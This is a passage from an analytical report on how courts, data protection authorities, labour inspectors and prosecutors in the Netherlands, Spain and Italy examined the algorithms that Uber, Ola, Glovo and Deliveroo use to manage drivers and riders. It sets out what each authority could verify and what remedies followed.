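There appears to be no public account of whether Uber paid or eventually explained the signals. Eurofound's database entry on the case, *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023), ends with the October ruling. By then, at least three years after the three drivers lost their accounts, one had a short description of a rule without its limit, and the other two had no explanation of the software. No court in this litigation had examined whether any of them had committed fraud.

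After complaints from French drivers, the Dutch data protection authority investigated how Uber handled access requests more generally. In January 2024 it announced a fine of €10 million. It found that Uber had put the request form deep inside the app, spread over several menus, and had answered requests with files that were hard to interpret. Uber had also failed to tell drivers how long it kept their data and which countries outside Europe it sent the data to. Uber objected to the decision. The authority noted that the company had already made improvements.

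The fine was for obstacles that affected every driver who wanted their data, whereas the Amsterdam penalties depended on two drivers who had spent years in court. But the fine did not cover the content of any explanation, so a driver could now find the form more easily and still receive an answer that left out how the software worked. The authority's later fine over blocked and closed accounts was more than 80 times as large.

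### Two rulings from the EU's Court of Justice

The Court of Justice has since ruled on two of the questions the parties disputed in Amsterdam. Both cases concerned credit scores, but the rulings interpret the same articles of the GDPR.

The first, case C-634/21, is the December 2023 ruling that an automated score can itself count as the decision. A lender had turned down a loan applicant after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When the applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, the agency described its method in general terms, withheld the weights as a trade secret and said the decision was the lender's. If the court had agreed, neither company would have had to explain the refusal, because SCHUFA had not formally decided anything and the lender did not know how the score worked.

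Uber's situation is not identical, because its software and reviewers belonged to the same company, but the ruling suggests that a fraud signal could count as the decision if reviewers nearly always follow it. A driver would then need to show only that reviewers relied heavily on the signal, not that their review was symbolic. This would close much of the gap that Metikoš identified, though a court would still need figures on how often reviewers disagreed with the software.

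In February 2025 the court ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, case C-203/22, on what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) summarises the ruling as entitling the customer to a concise, intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied". Handing over a complex formula would not meet this requirement. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different data about them would have changed the result.

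An explanation of that kind is more specific than the aggregate weights the Amsterdam court asked for, and it makes a limit harder to keep secret. Suppose the driver accused of cancellation fraud had 40 paid cancellations and 80 completed rides, a ratio of 0.5. If Uber told him that the rule would still have flagged him with 29 cancellations but not with 28, he could work out that the limit was between 0.35 and about 0.36. Uber could give a vaguer answer, such as "considerably fewer cancellations", but that would help an honest driver less.

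The Court of Justice requires a company that relies on trade secrets to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's case by case and decides what the person may see. In the cancellation case, Uber would therefore have to show the judge its limit before she ruled on whether to keep it from the driver, and she could check whether his ratio had exceeded it. How much this helps will depend on whether judges and authorities have the expertise to test what companies give them, as well as to decide whether it is confidential.

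### What one driver can check

The explanation of the cancellation rule is the most detailed that any of these drivers is known to have received, so it is a good example of what an individual can verify. The driver could count his own cancellations and rides, calculate the ratio and look for errors in Uber's data. He could also argue that the figures had an innocent reason, for instance that he often worked where passengers failed to turn up.

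He could not check whether his ratio exceeded the limit, whether Uber applied the same limit to everyone, or how many honest drivers the rule flagged. He had only Uber's word that its software had used the rule it described. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) argues that explanations produced after a decision are unreliable when the company and the person affected have opposing interests. For complex models, different methods of explanation can give different reasons for the same result, and the company chooses which method to use. A simple rule like Uber's gives the company less choice of explanation, but it could still mention one rule and leave out another that also contributed.

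Several drivers together could test more. If the rule depends only on the ratio, then among drivers who worked in the same period and under the same settings, everyone the software flagged should have a higher ratio than everyone it did not flag. If it flagged someone at 0.36 but did not flag someone at 0.45, Uber's explanation would be incomplete or wrong. If the two groups' ratios did not overlap, the drivers would have some confirmation of the rule and could estimate the secret limit from the gap. They would need to know which accounts the software had flagged, including those that the reviewers later cleared.

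Matching is harder to check in this way, because the result depends on the other drivers in the batch. A driver's access request does not normally reveal where those drivers were, because their locations are their own personal data. An authority with access to Uber's logs could reconstruct the batch, but the Amsterdam drivers did not ask for that and the court did not order it.

The collective action of 2026 tries to make up for this with data from many drivers. It builds on the appeal court's view of pricing and matching, but goes further and asks the court to declare both unlawful. WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, a summary of the claim, includes preliminary estimates by the economics consultancy Oxera, based on trip data that drivers obtained through access requests. Oxera estimated that 66.7% of the drivers in the UK data had lost income,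 on average the £5,300 a year that the claimants cite. In the Dutch data, 48% were earning less per hour, with an average loss of €7,508 a year. The doubts about the Oxford study's volunteers and about cause apply here too. But the figures do show that drivers' experiences differed widely, since about half of the Dutch group lost nothing, and nobody could have learned that from Uber's explanation to a single driver.

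## Glovo in Spain: labour inspectors and the evidence of control

Spanish labour inspectors and courts mostly asked whether Glovo directed its riders closely enough to be their employer. This was a simpler question than the Amsterdam drivers' question of how the software worked. Inspectors and courts could answer it from records of what the app required of riders and what happened to those who didn't comply. In the leading case, *Sentencia 805/2020, de 25 de septiembre de 2020* (2020), Spain's Supreme Court, the Tribunal Supremo, ruled on a claim by one rider.

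### A score that fell from 4.8 to 1

The rider became ill on 19 October 2017. He emailed Glovo over three days to say so and to ask it to remove him from the slots he had booked, and each time Glovo replied that it had. His score fell from 4.8 out of 5 on 18 October to 1 by 21 October. He went back to work on 24 and 25 October, when his score was 4.2 and then 5. He reported sick again on 27 October, made no more deliveries and sued, claiming that Glovo had in effect dismissed him for being ill.

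The courts knew these scores because Glovo had submitted its own record of them. Much of the other technical evidence came from an expert report Glovo had commissioned. The score depended on customers' ratings, the rider's efficiency in recent orders and work during "diamond hours", when demand was highest. A rider lost 0.3 points for each booked slot they missed, unless they reported a good reason. Riders with higher scores got priority for work.

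The report also described how Glovo assigned orders automatically. The software was an optimiser that looked for the combination of orders and riders with the lowest total cost. In Italy two years later, Glovo described something closer to picking the nearest courier. The Spanish courts never established what the "costs" were and could rule without doing so.

Glovo's evidence included a test of its claim that riders could refuse orders without a penalty. This rider had given up eight orders after accepting them, and a comparison of those dates with his scores over the following days showed no resulting drop. This was a proper check of the rule against records, but eight orders from one rider cannot show that the rule worked the same way for everyone.

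A labour court and then Madrid's regional high court ruled for Glovo, because the rider could choose his hours, refuse orders and work for other companies. The Supreme Court reached the opposite conclusion from the same facts.

### What counted as control

The lower courts had concentrated on what the rider was allowed to do, but the Supreme Court also considered the consequences for him. If he wasn't available at busy times, his score fell, and so did his chances of getting work later. The court regarded this as equivalent to losing employment and pay, so his freedom to choose his hours was largely theoretical.

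| Feature of the work | What the court concluded |
|---|---|
| The software scored the rider almost daily, partly on customers' ratings. | Glovo evaluated his performance and influenced when he worked. |
| GPS tracked him during deliveries and recorded the kilometres. | Glovo could supervise him in real time. |
| Glovo set a maximum delivery time and told riders how to address customers. | Glovo controlled how he worked, as well as the result. |
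| The contract listed 13 kinds of misconduct for which Glovo could end it. | Glovo had disciplinary powers like an employer's. |
| Glovo set the prices and the rider's pay, and prepared his invoices. | He was not running a business of his own. |

Some facts favoured Glovo. The rider was liable to customers for damaged goods and supplied his own motorbike and phone. The court gave these facts less weight because he could not have done the work without Glovo's platform and really decided only his vehicle and his route.

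The court was less precise about how the software used riders' ratings. It wrote that the software assigned orders according to them, but the expert report described a calculation of costs, and Spain's data protection authority later said the score determined who could book hours first. The score may have affected bookings, orders or both. The conclusion about control holds in each case, because a rider who cannot book good hours gets fewer orders.

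The court declared that the rider had been an employee. It did not overturn the rejection of his dismissal claims, partly because this type of appeal requires citing a conflicting judgment and his lawyer had not cited one on that issue. The court did not order Glovo to change the app.

### Fines and unpaid contributions

When inspectors find that a company has wrongly treated employees as self-employed, they can demand the social security contributions it should have paid as an employer, and fine it as a punishment on top. News reports often call the total a fine, which makes the punishment look larger than it is.

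In September 2022 the labour inspectorate demanded about €79 million from Glovo over 10,614 riders, 8,331 in Barcelona and 2,283 in Valencia, according to La Marea's *Multa de 79 millones a Glovo por trabajar con falsos autónomos* (2022). A press report reposted by Boorghani attributes €63.2 million to Barcelona and €15.7 million to Valencia. Argia's *Lehen isun handia ezarri dio banaketa enpresa bati Espainiako rider legeak* appears to say that €24.5 million of the total was for contributions, although the English translation garbles the number. If that is right, the inspectorate demanded about €2,300 per rider in contributions and €5,100 in fines.

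In January 2023 the labour ministry demanded another €56.7 million, according to Reuters' *Spain* (2023). Glovo said it would appeal. The two demands total about €136 million, so the roughly €450 million the Spanish authorities are now seeking must include other demands.

The dates matter because the Rider Law made it easier from August 2021 to show that delivery riders were employees. Before then, inspectors had to prove control from the facts, as in the Supreme Court case. Verdict Foodservice reports that the ministry's 2022 allegation concerned the period after the law took effect. Wingdings Translator's *Labor fines Glovo with 79 million for employing false self employed* instead places the inspections between May 2018 and August 2021. The earlier period seems more likely, and Glovo also said that the period inspected for the January 2023 demand came before the law.

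Press coverage gives much more detail on the money than on the records the inspectors used. La Marea quotes their conclusion that Glovo was "not a mere intermediary" and set the essential conditions of the service, which follows the Supreme Court's ruling almost word for word. The court had decided the case of one rider, and the inspectors applied its reasoning to thousands. Applying one ruling to many workers is easier with an app than in a workplace where each supervisor has their own methods, because riders in the same city generally work under the same rules.

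To calculate contributions, inspectors would then need to know who had worked, when, and for how much. Glovo had to keep much of this information to pay its riders. The inspectors would not need an explanation of how the software chose a rider for an order.

Inspectors still depend on the company to hand over its records. Catalan News' *Glovo fined €79 million for breaching workers' rights* (2022) reports that Spain's labour minister, Yolanda Díaz, accused Glovo of violating workers' fundamental rights and obstructing the inspection, both "very serious" breaches. But according to the report on Boorghani, only a tiny part of the total was for obstruction. A company that expects a large bill for misclassifying workers may therefore have little to lose by withholding evidence.

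In August 2026 the high court of Murcia ruled on one appeal involving a much smaller group, upholding the authorities' decision to register 140 Glovo riders as employees, according to LegalToday's *El TSJ de Murcia confirma las altas en la Seguridad Social* (2026).

### The criminal case and the move to employment

Glovo's chief executive, Óscar Pierre, is also under criminal investigation for an alleged offence against workers' rights. In July 2026 his lawyers asked the court to close the case and accused the labour inspectorate of bias and "possible secondary motivations", according to Público's *El jefe de Glovo pide el archivo de la causa* (2026). The judge refused in September and began the stage that precedes a trial (Qué!, *Glovo y los falsos autónomos*, 2026).

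According to Público's *El juez deja a un paso de juicio al jefe de Glovo* (2026), the judge reasoned that Glovo had kept the same relationship with its riders despite court rulings that it had to hire them. The riders' scores and locations help to show that relationship, but a criminal court also has to consider what Pierre knew and decided. Internal messages and board papers are likely to be better evidence of that than anything in the app.

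Glovo announced in December 2024 that it would employ its riders in Spain, but disputes have continued. Riders went on strike for three days in April 2026 over layoffs and alleged labour abuse, according to teleSUR's *Spain* (2026). In September the Catalan labour inspectorate opened a case against Glovo and its subcontractors for continuing deliveries during a heatwave (Europa Press' *La Inspección de Trabajo de Cataluña abre un expediente sancionador a Glovo* (2026)). The fine could reach €49,180, according to Qué!'s *Las claves del expediente a Glovo por repartir en plena ola* (2026).

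In the heatwave case, too, inspectors could learn a lot from records of what the software did. Comparing order times with the hours of the red alert would show whether deliveries continued, without revealing anything about how Glovo assigned them.

### A works council's right to know the rules

The Rider Law began as an emergency decree in May 2021, based on an agreement between the government, the two main unions and the employers' associations, and became Law 12/2021 that September. It presumes that delivery riders are employees when a platform manages them through an algorithm. Its preamble, in the official gazette (BOE, 2021), says that the law adopts the Supreme Court's criteria and that many of the court rulings on platforms began with the labour inspectorate's work.

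The law also gave works councils, which employees elect to represent them, the right to be told the parameters, rules and instructions behind any algorithm or AI system that affects decisions about working conditions or about getting and keeping a job. This right covers profiling and applies in all companies, not just platforms.

A works council could ask about the three factors in the Supreme Court case's score, their weights, the 0.3-point penalty and the accepted reasons for absence, and would learn how the score was supposed to work. But the law does not mention source code, logs or test results, so the council might be unable to check whether the software followed those rules.

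There appears to be no published count of how often works councils have used their right to information about algorithms, or of what companies told them. One obstacle is that self-employed riders have no works council at the platform. Ribón Seisdedos and López García argue that the Rider Law seemed likely to strengthen union representation, but that platforms stopped this by getting round the law. Companies that did not recognise their riders as employees could therefore also avoid explaining their algorithms to the riders' representatives.

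The closest evidence comes from individual access requests under the GDPR. For *Empowering Collective Bargaining in the Platform Economy with Data and Algorithms*, Rodríguez Fernández, Cruces Aguilera and colleagues (2025) helped riders at Glovo and Just Eat, another delivery company, request their data. Both companies supplied some data, which the researchers call limited. Many workers did not know they had a right to their data, feared repercussions for asking and knew little about how algorithms affected their work. The researchers warn that they received too few replies to represent the whole sector.

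The data were limited, but the researchers used Just Eat's records of working hours and rest periods to check whether the company was complying with its collective agreement. As in the inspectorate's cases, they needed a clear rule and a record of what happened, but not an explanation of the algorithm.

### Spain's data protection authority

The Spanish data protection authority, the AEPD, investigated Glovo's platform after a warning in 2020 from the Garante, with which it had carried out a joint operation. It inspected the platform in February and March 2020. The first case lapsed because the AEPD missed the nine-month deadline for a decision, so it opened a second and decided it on 7 March 2023. Glovo appealed to the AEPD itself, which rejected the company's arguments in the *Resolución de recurso de reposición*.

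The AEPD fined Glovo €550,000 because staff could see riders' data that they did not need, including data from other countries. Privacy International's *Glovo fined €550,000 in Spain* says the data staff could see included the details of each delivery, riders' scores and their messages to the platform. Glovo received only a warning over the excellence score. It had described the score to riders in videos and on a blog, but had not told them that it used the score to make automated decisions.

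Glovo denied making any automated decisions. Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, found that the software handled every step of the booking process and that people intervened only when a rider complained.

Glovo relied on an expert's analysis of its logs. Of 16,175 entries between 20 March and 1 April 2020, 38.6%, or about 6,240, recorded one of 29 staff members removing a rider from a slot the rider had booked. The AEPD replied that such interventions did not change how the software had decided the booking order.

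The AEPD's argument is convincing because the log recorded a different decision. Removing someone from a slot does not affect who had the first chance to book it, and some riders may have asked to be removed, as the sick rider had in 2017. The dates also fell within Spain's first Covid lockdown, when bookings were probably unusual. A record of how often staff changed riders' scores or positions before the calendar opened would have been better evidence.

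Unlike the Garante, the AEPD did not order Glovo to check whether its algorithms gave correct results.

### Was the score right?

The Supreme Court could treat the score as evidence of control because a rider who wasn't available at busy times got a lower score, and therefore less access to work. The court didn't have to decide whether the score was accurate or fair, since a platform can control riders just as effectively with an accurate score as with a faulty one.

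Judging the score itself would have taken more evidence, as the sick rider's case shows. His score fell by 3.8 points in three days. If missed slots were the only cause, he must have missed at least 13:

3.8 / 0.3 ≈ 12.7

This is possible if the slots were short, but Glovo had told him it had removed them. Glovo may have counted them anyway, or another part of the score may have fallen. The judgment also doesn't explain how he had regained 3.2 points by his first day back.

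To check the calculation, an inspector would need the exact formula in use that week and the rider's bookings, check-ins and customer ratings. To find out whether Glovo treated sick riders fairly, the inspector could count how many of the absences riders had reported as illness still led to a penalty. The result might have mattered to this rider's claim that Glovo had discriminated against him because of his health, but it would not have affected whether he was an employee.

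## Glovo in Milan: prosecutors recalculate riders' paid hours

Glovo's chief executive, Óscar Pierre, is under criminal investigation in Milan as well as in Spain. The Milan prosecutors accuse him and Foodinho, Glovo's Italian company, of exploiting about 40,000 riders across Italy, about 2,000 of them in Milan, by paying them too little. In February 2026 they put Foodinho under judicial control, in which an administrator works alongside management to end an illegal practice. When Foodinho offered to raise pay, the prosecutors used a month of the company's figures to check how much the raise was worth.

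### The accusation and the administrator

The alleged crime is *caporalato*, an employer's exploitation of workers in need. Foodinho had told the Garante it was using facial recognition to fight it. A 2016 law allows judicial control before any conviction. According to *La “mite” inquisizione* (2026), a comment by the Italian criminal lawyers' association (Unione delle Camere Penali Italiane), the prosecutors first ordered judicial control themselves as an urgent measure. Judge Roberto Crepaldi confirmed it on 19 February.

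The Carabinieri's labour unit interviewed 41 riders, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Gip validates commissioner of Glovo*. The riders described working nine or ten hours a day, at least six days a week. Investigators also examined the devices the riders had used for the app, and the results supported their accounts. Eurofound (2026) mentions testimony from 39 migrant workers and average pay of €2.50 per delivery.

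L'Indipendente's *Caporalato e sfruttamento* (2026) reports that 75% of riders in the prosecutors' sample earned less than the poverty line, by an average of about €5,000 gross a year. Il Sole 24 Ore reports pay up to 77% below the poverty threshold and up to 82% below the sector's collective agreement, but these are the most extreme cases. A few dozen interviews are good evidence of what happened to people who depended on Glovo for a living, but weaker evidence about all 40,000 riders, many of whom probably work far fewer hours.

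Crepaldi wrote that Foodinho must introduce an algorithm "capable of guaranteeing" an income compatible with the Italian constitution, which entitles workers to enough pay for a free and dignified life. He also told the company to recalculate what it had paid so far. He held that even self-employed riders are entitled to minimum hourly pay based on national collective agreements. Unlike the Garante's orders to Foodinho, which had mostly concerned data and procedures, this order concerned a result that an outsider could measure in euros per hour. It could work only if everyone agreed on which hours to count.

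The administrator, the accountant Andrea Adriano Romanò, must regularise the riders' position, check for working conditions that the law treats as signs of exploitation, and adopt measures to prevent them, including measures the company has not proposed. He does not replace Foodinho's management. Some newspapers reported that Foodinho now had to hire all 40,000 riders, but Glovo replied that neither the court nor the prosecutors had ordered this (LaPresse, 2026). The judge's later ruling supports the company on this point.

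Deliveroo's Italian company soon faced the same measure, over about 20,000 riders. L'Unione Sarda's *Deliveroo also faces judicial review over gangmastering* names its administrator as Massimiliano Poppi. According to Il Sole 24 Ore's *The gip of Milan validates the judicial control of Deliveroo*, Crepaldi confirmed that order too, finding that most riders said they worked much more than a normal week but earned less than the national agreement provided. Deliveroo said it complied fully with Italian law.

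### Foodinho's offer

Il Post's *Il piano di Glovo per uscire dal controllo giudiziario* (2026) explains that companies under judicial control in Milan usually negotiate an end to it by proposing changes to the prosecutors. Foodinho proposed to raise the minimum pay for a delivery from €2.50 to €3 and the hourly minimum from €10 to €14, and to negotiate a collective agreement for riders. The new rates took effect on 1 June 2026, and that month the company asked the judge to lift the control.

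Glovo put the cost of the increase at about €12 million a year. Divided among 40,000 riders, that is €300 each. This is little for a 40% rise in the hourly minimum, probably because many riders work only occasionally and others already earned more than the minimum.

USB, a union that represents some of the riders, objected in *GLOVO aumenta le tariffe?* (2026) that Glovo was not really introducing hourly pay. According to the union, the algorithm would still set a price for each delivery, and riders would still earn nothing while waiting for orders. It said these waits were especially long under free login.

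The hourly minimum also depended on a new way of counting time. Glovo had previously used its own estimate of how long a delivery should take. It now proposed to use what it called "capped effective time". Vinciguerra (2026), in *Glovo, la Procura di Milano contro l’algoritmo*, describes this as the time a rider actually spends on a delivery, up to a maximum for each of four segments of the delivery. The algorithm sets these maximums, or caps, from statistics. In symbols:

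recognised time = min(t₁, c₁) + min(t₂, c₂) + min(t₃, c₃) + min(t₄, c₄)

Here t is the time the rider spends on a segment, c is the cap for that segment, and "min" takes the smaller of the two.

### A delivery with caps

The delivery below is invented, as are the caps and the division into segments. The restaurant is slow with the food, and the rider then runs into traffic.

| Segment | Actual minutes | Cap | Recognised minutes |
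|---|---|---|---|
| Riding to the restaurant | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| Waiting at the restaurant | 16 | 7 | 7 |
| Riding to the customer | 12 | 10 | 10 |
| Handing over the order | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| **Total** | **40** | **31** | **29** |

The rider spends 40 minutes on the delivery, but only 29 count toward the guaranteed minimum. At €14 an hour, the minimum for this delivery is €6.77 instead of €9.33. Over the full 40 minutes, €6.77 comes to €10.15 an hour.

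Capping each segment separately also removes more time than a single cap on the whole delivery would. The rider was a minute under the cap on both the first and last segments, but those two minutes could not offset the delay at the restaurant. Under a single 31-minute cap, the full 31 minutes would have counted.

There is a reasonable case for capping paid time. If Glovo paid for every minute, a rider could earn more by dawdling, and the company would struggle to tell this from bad traffic. A cap high enough to cover 95% of deliveries would deal with the worst cases and rarely affect anyone else, whereas a cap at the median would remove time from half of all deliveries, including many in which the rider had done nothing wrong. The prosecutor, Paolo Storari, complained that riders could not see how Glovo set its caps, and called the system "completely opaque".

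### The test on June's figures

The prosecutors could see the effect of the caps without knowing what the caps were. Italy's competition authority had obtained figures from Glovo for June 2026, the first month of the new rates, and the prosecutors received them on 6 August. According to Domani's *Glovo, i pm di Milano*, technical consultants appointed by the prosecutor analysed the new measures, while Vinciguerra attributes the calculation to the judicial administrators.

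| June 2026 | Figure |
|---|---|
| Riders | about 26,000 |
| Hours of effective time | 1,197,000 |
| Hours recognised | about 855,000 (71.4%) |
| Hours not recognised | about 342,000 (28.6%) |
| Effective hours per rider | 46 |
| Unrecognised hours per rider | 13 |

The first four rows come from press accounts of the prosecutors' opinion, allowing for rounding, and the last two are calculated from them by division. The calculation is a simple subtraction that required the hours riders had spent, the hours Glovo had recognised, and assurance that both totals covered the same riders in the same month. It could be done without the source code, the caps or an explanation of how the algorithm set them.

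Neither of the Garante's decisions on Foodinho contains a comparable measurement, although its inspectors had far more access to the company's systems. The prosecutors' test also probably covered every rider active in June. The 41 riders interviewed at the start of the case had described working 54 to 60 hours a week, but the average rider in June spent about 11 hours a week on deliveries. This confirms that most of the interviewed riders worked much more than average.

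The figures also put the promised increase in perspective. If Glovo guarantees €14 for each recognised hour and recognises 71.4% of the hours, it guarantees an average of €10 for each hour riders actually spend on deliveries:

14 × 0.714 = 10.0

That equals the old hourly minimum, though the two are not strictly comparable because the old one was based on estimated time. Storari complained that riders could not tell whether they gained from the change of method. Glovo could have answered this by applying both methods to the same deliveries in June and publishing the difference for each rider.

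The totals cannot show why Glovo did not recognise some of the riders' time. A few very long waits at restaurants or a small cut to almost every delivery could produce the same 28.6%. Glovo could address the long waits by paying for restaurant delays separately, but it would have to raise the caps to fix the small cuts. To tell which happened, the consultants would need the actual and recognised time for each segment of each delivery.

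The test also relied on Glovo to report the hours correctly. The investigators could have checked a sample against riders' phones, as they had done with the interviews, but the accounts of the opinion do not mention such a check. The data covered only June, soon after the rates changed, so data from a longer period could give a somewhat different percentage.

### Delivery time or logged-in time?

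Press reports disagree about what the 1.197 million hours measure. Il Post describes this baseline as all the time between logging in and logging out. If so, the missing 28.6% would be mostly waiting time between orders. Vinciguerra describes it as effective time, meaning time spent on deliveries. In that case, the caps alone removed the 28.6%.

The second account is almost certainly right. When the competition authority asked Glovo for riders' log-in hours, the company answered that the data was "not available", so a calculation based on the company's June figures could hardly have used those hours. USB's *Rider* (2026) also says that Glovo failed to pay for 30% of delivery time, in addition to waiting time, which it had never paid for. The union is not neutral, since its lawyer submitted a brief for riders in the case. But it had access to the arguments, and its account is consistent with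 the log-in data being unavailable.

The confusion may come from the prosecutors' opinion, which makes both complaints. Sky TG24's *Glovo, pm Milano* (2026) quotes its objection that Glovo counts only the time spent on each delivery, not the whole time riders make themselves available. Domani adds that Glovo ignores the time between one delivery and the next. These are reasonable objections to the pay system, but the 28.6% figure does not measure either problem.

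The unpaid share of a rider's whole working day would therefore be higher. Suppose a rider waits 15 minutes between orders for every 45 minutes of delivering. If Glovo recognises 71.4% of the delivery time, it recognises 32 minutes of that hour, or 54%. The true share is unknown because nobody outside the company has the log-in hours. Waiting time also matters legally because a Turin court has ruled that riders must be paid for it, according to a headline carried in Zazoom's *Rider Glovo il gip respinge l’istanza del pm* (2026).

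### What the average of €13.76 means

According to Il Post, the prosecutors also found that more than half of the riders earned less than €14 an hour, with an average of €13.76. Glovo said practically all of them reached €14. The two sides probably divided the same pay by different numbers of hours.

The table treats €13.76 as total pay divided by total hours, and shows the results if those hours include all delivery time or only recognised time.

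| | €13.76 per hour of delivery time | €13.76 per recognised hour |
|---|---|---|
| Total pay in June | €16.5 million | €11.8 million |
| Pay per hour of delivery time | €13.76 | €9.83 |
| Pay per recognised hour | €19.26 | €13.76 |
| Average shortfall per rider, at €14 for all delivery time | €11 a month | €192 a month |

The left-hand column is more plausible. Glovo applied its guarantee to recognised hours, so if the system worked, few riders should have earned less than €14 per recognised hour. More than half of all riders could still have fallen short on the longer count. Both statements would then be true, which would also help explain why Glovo expected such a large increase in the hourly minimum to cost so little. At an average of €19 per recognised hour, most riders would rarely have needed the guarantee.

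On this reading, Glovo still paid riders for the deliveries they made during the 28% of delivery time it left out when checking whether they had reached the minimum, so calling that time unpaid is misleading. The average rider fell short of €14 an hour by 24 cents, or less than 2%. The prosecutors' calculation shows that Glovo's guarantee was much weaker than it sounded, but it doesn't show that riders lost more than a quarter of their pay.

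The average also doesn't show how far individual riders fell short. A rider who often collects from slow restaurants might earn €10 an hour, while one working in a compact city centre might earn €18. For a case about poverty pay, the most useful figures would be the number of riders below €14, how far below they were, and how many hours they worked. It is unclear from Il Post's wording whether €13.76 is the average for all the riders or only for those below the target.

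Unpaid waiting lowers these hourly figures further. A rider who earns €13.76 per hour of delivery time and waits 15 minutes for every 45 minutes of delivering earns €10.32 for each hour logged in.

### Glovo's reply and the missing hours

Glovo said the calculation was mistaken. It also said it had agreed the pay increase with the prosecutors and was surprised that they had changed their position. It insisted that the riders were self-employed and now earned more than they would under the logistics sector's collective agreement.

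Deliveroo's agreement with the same prosecutors became public two days after newspapers reported their opinion on Glovo. According to a headline reproduced in Zazoom's *La procura di Milano fa appello al Riesame contro l'ordinanza del gip* (2026), the agreement raised the hourly minimum from €10 to €14 with "time limits". USB called it the model that the prosecutors had just rejected for Glovo. If Deliveroo's limits work like Glovo's caps, the prosecutors have treated the two companies inconsistently, but the limits might be looser, or riders might be able to check them. The same comparison of actual and recognised hours would show whether the agreements differ in practice.

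Glovo's answer about log-in hours is hard to accept without further explanation, because its software has to identify which riders are logged in before it can offer them orders. If Glovo does not store this information, the administrator could require it to start. If Glovo stores it but has never totalled it by rider and month, an analyst with database access could probably do so.

Data was also missing in a case that four riders brought against Foodinho in Milan. They sought recognition as employees or something close to it, and unpaid wages for 2019 to 2025. The judge asked for records of their shifts and of the incentive system. In January 2026 Foodinho's general manager for Italy, Rafael Narvaez Gracia, told the court that the company had begun deleting historical data in May 2025 on its privacy officer's instructions, as LaPresse (2026) reported. Foodinho said the data no longer existed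 because the company had abolished the incentive system.

The deletion began six months after the Garante ordered Foodinho to set proper storage periods, so it may have been an attempt to comply. The deletion cannot explain why log-in hours for June 2026 were unavailable, but it shows how a rule that protects riders' privacy can also leave them without evidence about their pay. Keeping monthly totals of each rider's logged-in, delivery and recognised hours would largely avoid this conflict, because the totals reveal much less than a map of every route and are enough to repeat the prosecutors' test.

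### The judge's order and the appeal

In an eight-page opinion dated 18 August, Storari asked Crepaldi to keep the control in place and to make Foodinho pay riders for the time they actually spend working. According to Vinciguerra, Storari also wanted the company to make the algorithm understandable to workers and the state.

Storari's most far-reaching request was that Foodinho give riders employment contracts. He relied partly on a 2026 Italian decree that presumes employment when a platform directs and controls the work. He argued that a rider's theoretical freedom to refuse a delivery is not the same as being able to negotiate its price. He estimated that Foodinho had avoided €38 million in social security contributions over three years by treating riders as self-employed. Vinciguerra writes that the request applied at least to the riders who worked most, such as 4,000 people who each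 made about 4,000 deliveries a year. Glovo threatened to leave Italy rather than employ even these riders.

On 21 September Crepaldi kept the judicial control in place but refused to impose employment contracts, because the labour court has to decide whether riders are employees. According to NT+ Lavoro's *Spazio alla contrattazione per tutelare le condizioni di lavoro*, he held that the prosecutors should intervene only to secure minimum pay, not to decide the type of contract.

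The calculation of hours therefore remained central to the case. If Foodinho has to guarantee minimum pay without employing anyone, someone must still decide whether the minimum covers recognised time, all delivery time or all logged-in time. Press accounts of the order do not report that Crepaldi chose one of these or ruled on the prosecutors' figure of 28%.

The prosecutors appealed two days later to the Riesame, the court that reviews such measures, and again asked for all the riders to become employees. There appears to be no public report of a ruling by early December 2026. While the control lasts, the administrator can repeat the test on later months and ask Glovo for the segment times and log-in records that the first test lacked.

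## What inspectors could verify and what the remedies changed

The table compares eight proceedings. "Checked" means an authority or court compared a company's statement with other evidence, even if that evidence also came from the company.

| Case | Asked for | Seen | Checked | Taken on the company's word | Remedy | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliveroo, Bologna court, 2020 | Proof that the ranking did not penalise strikers | Contract, web pages, witnesses | Deliveroo's account, against its own web pages and witness | That the ranking had ended | Publication of the ruling, €50,000 in damages | Deliveroo had already dropped the ranking |
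| Deliveroo, Garante, 2021 | System access, data register, lists of alerts | Live order, payment and message systems | Storage periods, staff access | Ranking formula, inputs to order assignment | €2.5 million fine, notices, impact assessment, error checks | No public report on compliance |
| Glovo, Garante, 2021 | System access, descriptions of algorithms | Live platform, score spreadsheet | Who could open scores and change settings | Score weights, order assignment | €2.6 million fine, similar orders | The Garante found most faults again in 2024 |
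| Glovo, Garante, 2024 | System access, data exports, data behind the expert report | Live platform, database tables, a server reply | Reasons for closing accounts, full slots, the fixed rating | Score formula, order assignment | €5 million fine, ban on facial recognition, deletion, many corrections | Some changes during the case, no public report since |
| Uber and Ola, Amsterdam courts, 2021–2023 | Drivers' data and explanations | The companies' descriptions, some personal data | Very little | Fraud rules and their limits | Disclosure, with daily penalties for Uber | One partial explanation, €584,000 in penalties |
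| Glovo, Spanish Supreme Court, 2020 | Evidence of control | Contract, one rider's scores, the company's expert report | Scores against the dates of absences and refused orders | How the software calculated scores and costs | Employee status for one rider | Inspectors applied the reasoning to thousands |
| Glovo, AEPD, 2023 | Access to the platform | Booking system, the expert's log analysis | Staff access to riders' data | The count of staff interventions | €550,000 fine, a warning | The AEPD rejected Glovo's appeal |
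| Glovo, Milan prosecutors, 2026 | Riders' hours and pay | June totals, interviews, riders' phones | Share of delivery time recognised | The totals, and the absence of log-in hours | Administrator beside management | Control still in place after the September ruling |

Order assignment was the part of the software that authorities checked least. No published account describes an authority reconstructing a single assignment.

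Foodinho told the Garante that 321 people could open the Live Map of couriers' positions for the Italian company, 256 of them at outside call centres. But according to the 2024 Garante Privacy decision, it would not say how many people on the whole platform could view couriers across borders, because it considered the question outside the Garante's powers.

### Five levels of evidence

Different kinds of evidence support different claims about a system.

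| Evidence | What it can show | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Documents and statements | A company states a rule | All eight cases |
| Observed use | A function exists | The Garante's and the AEPD's inspections |
| Logs | Software or staff applied a rule | The second Italian Glovo case and, for one rider, the Spanish Supreme Court case |
| Outcome data for groups | The system affects people, or affects some more than others | The Milan prosecutors' June figures and the Oxford study of Uber drivers |
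| Controlled test | One factor causes the effect | The researchers' test of the Glovo app on an idle phone |

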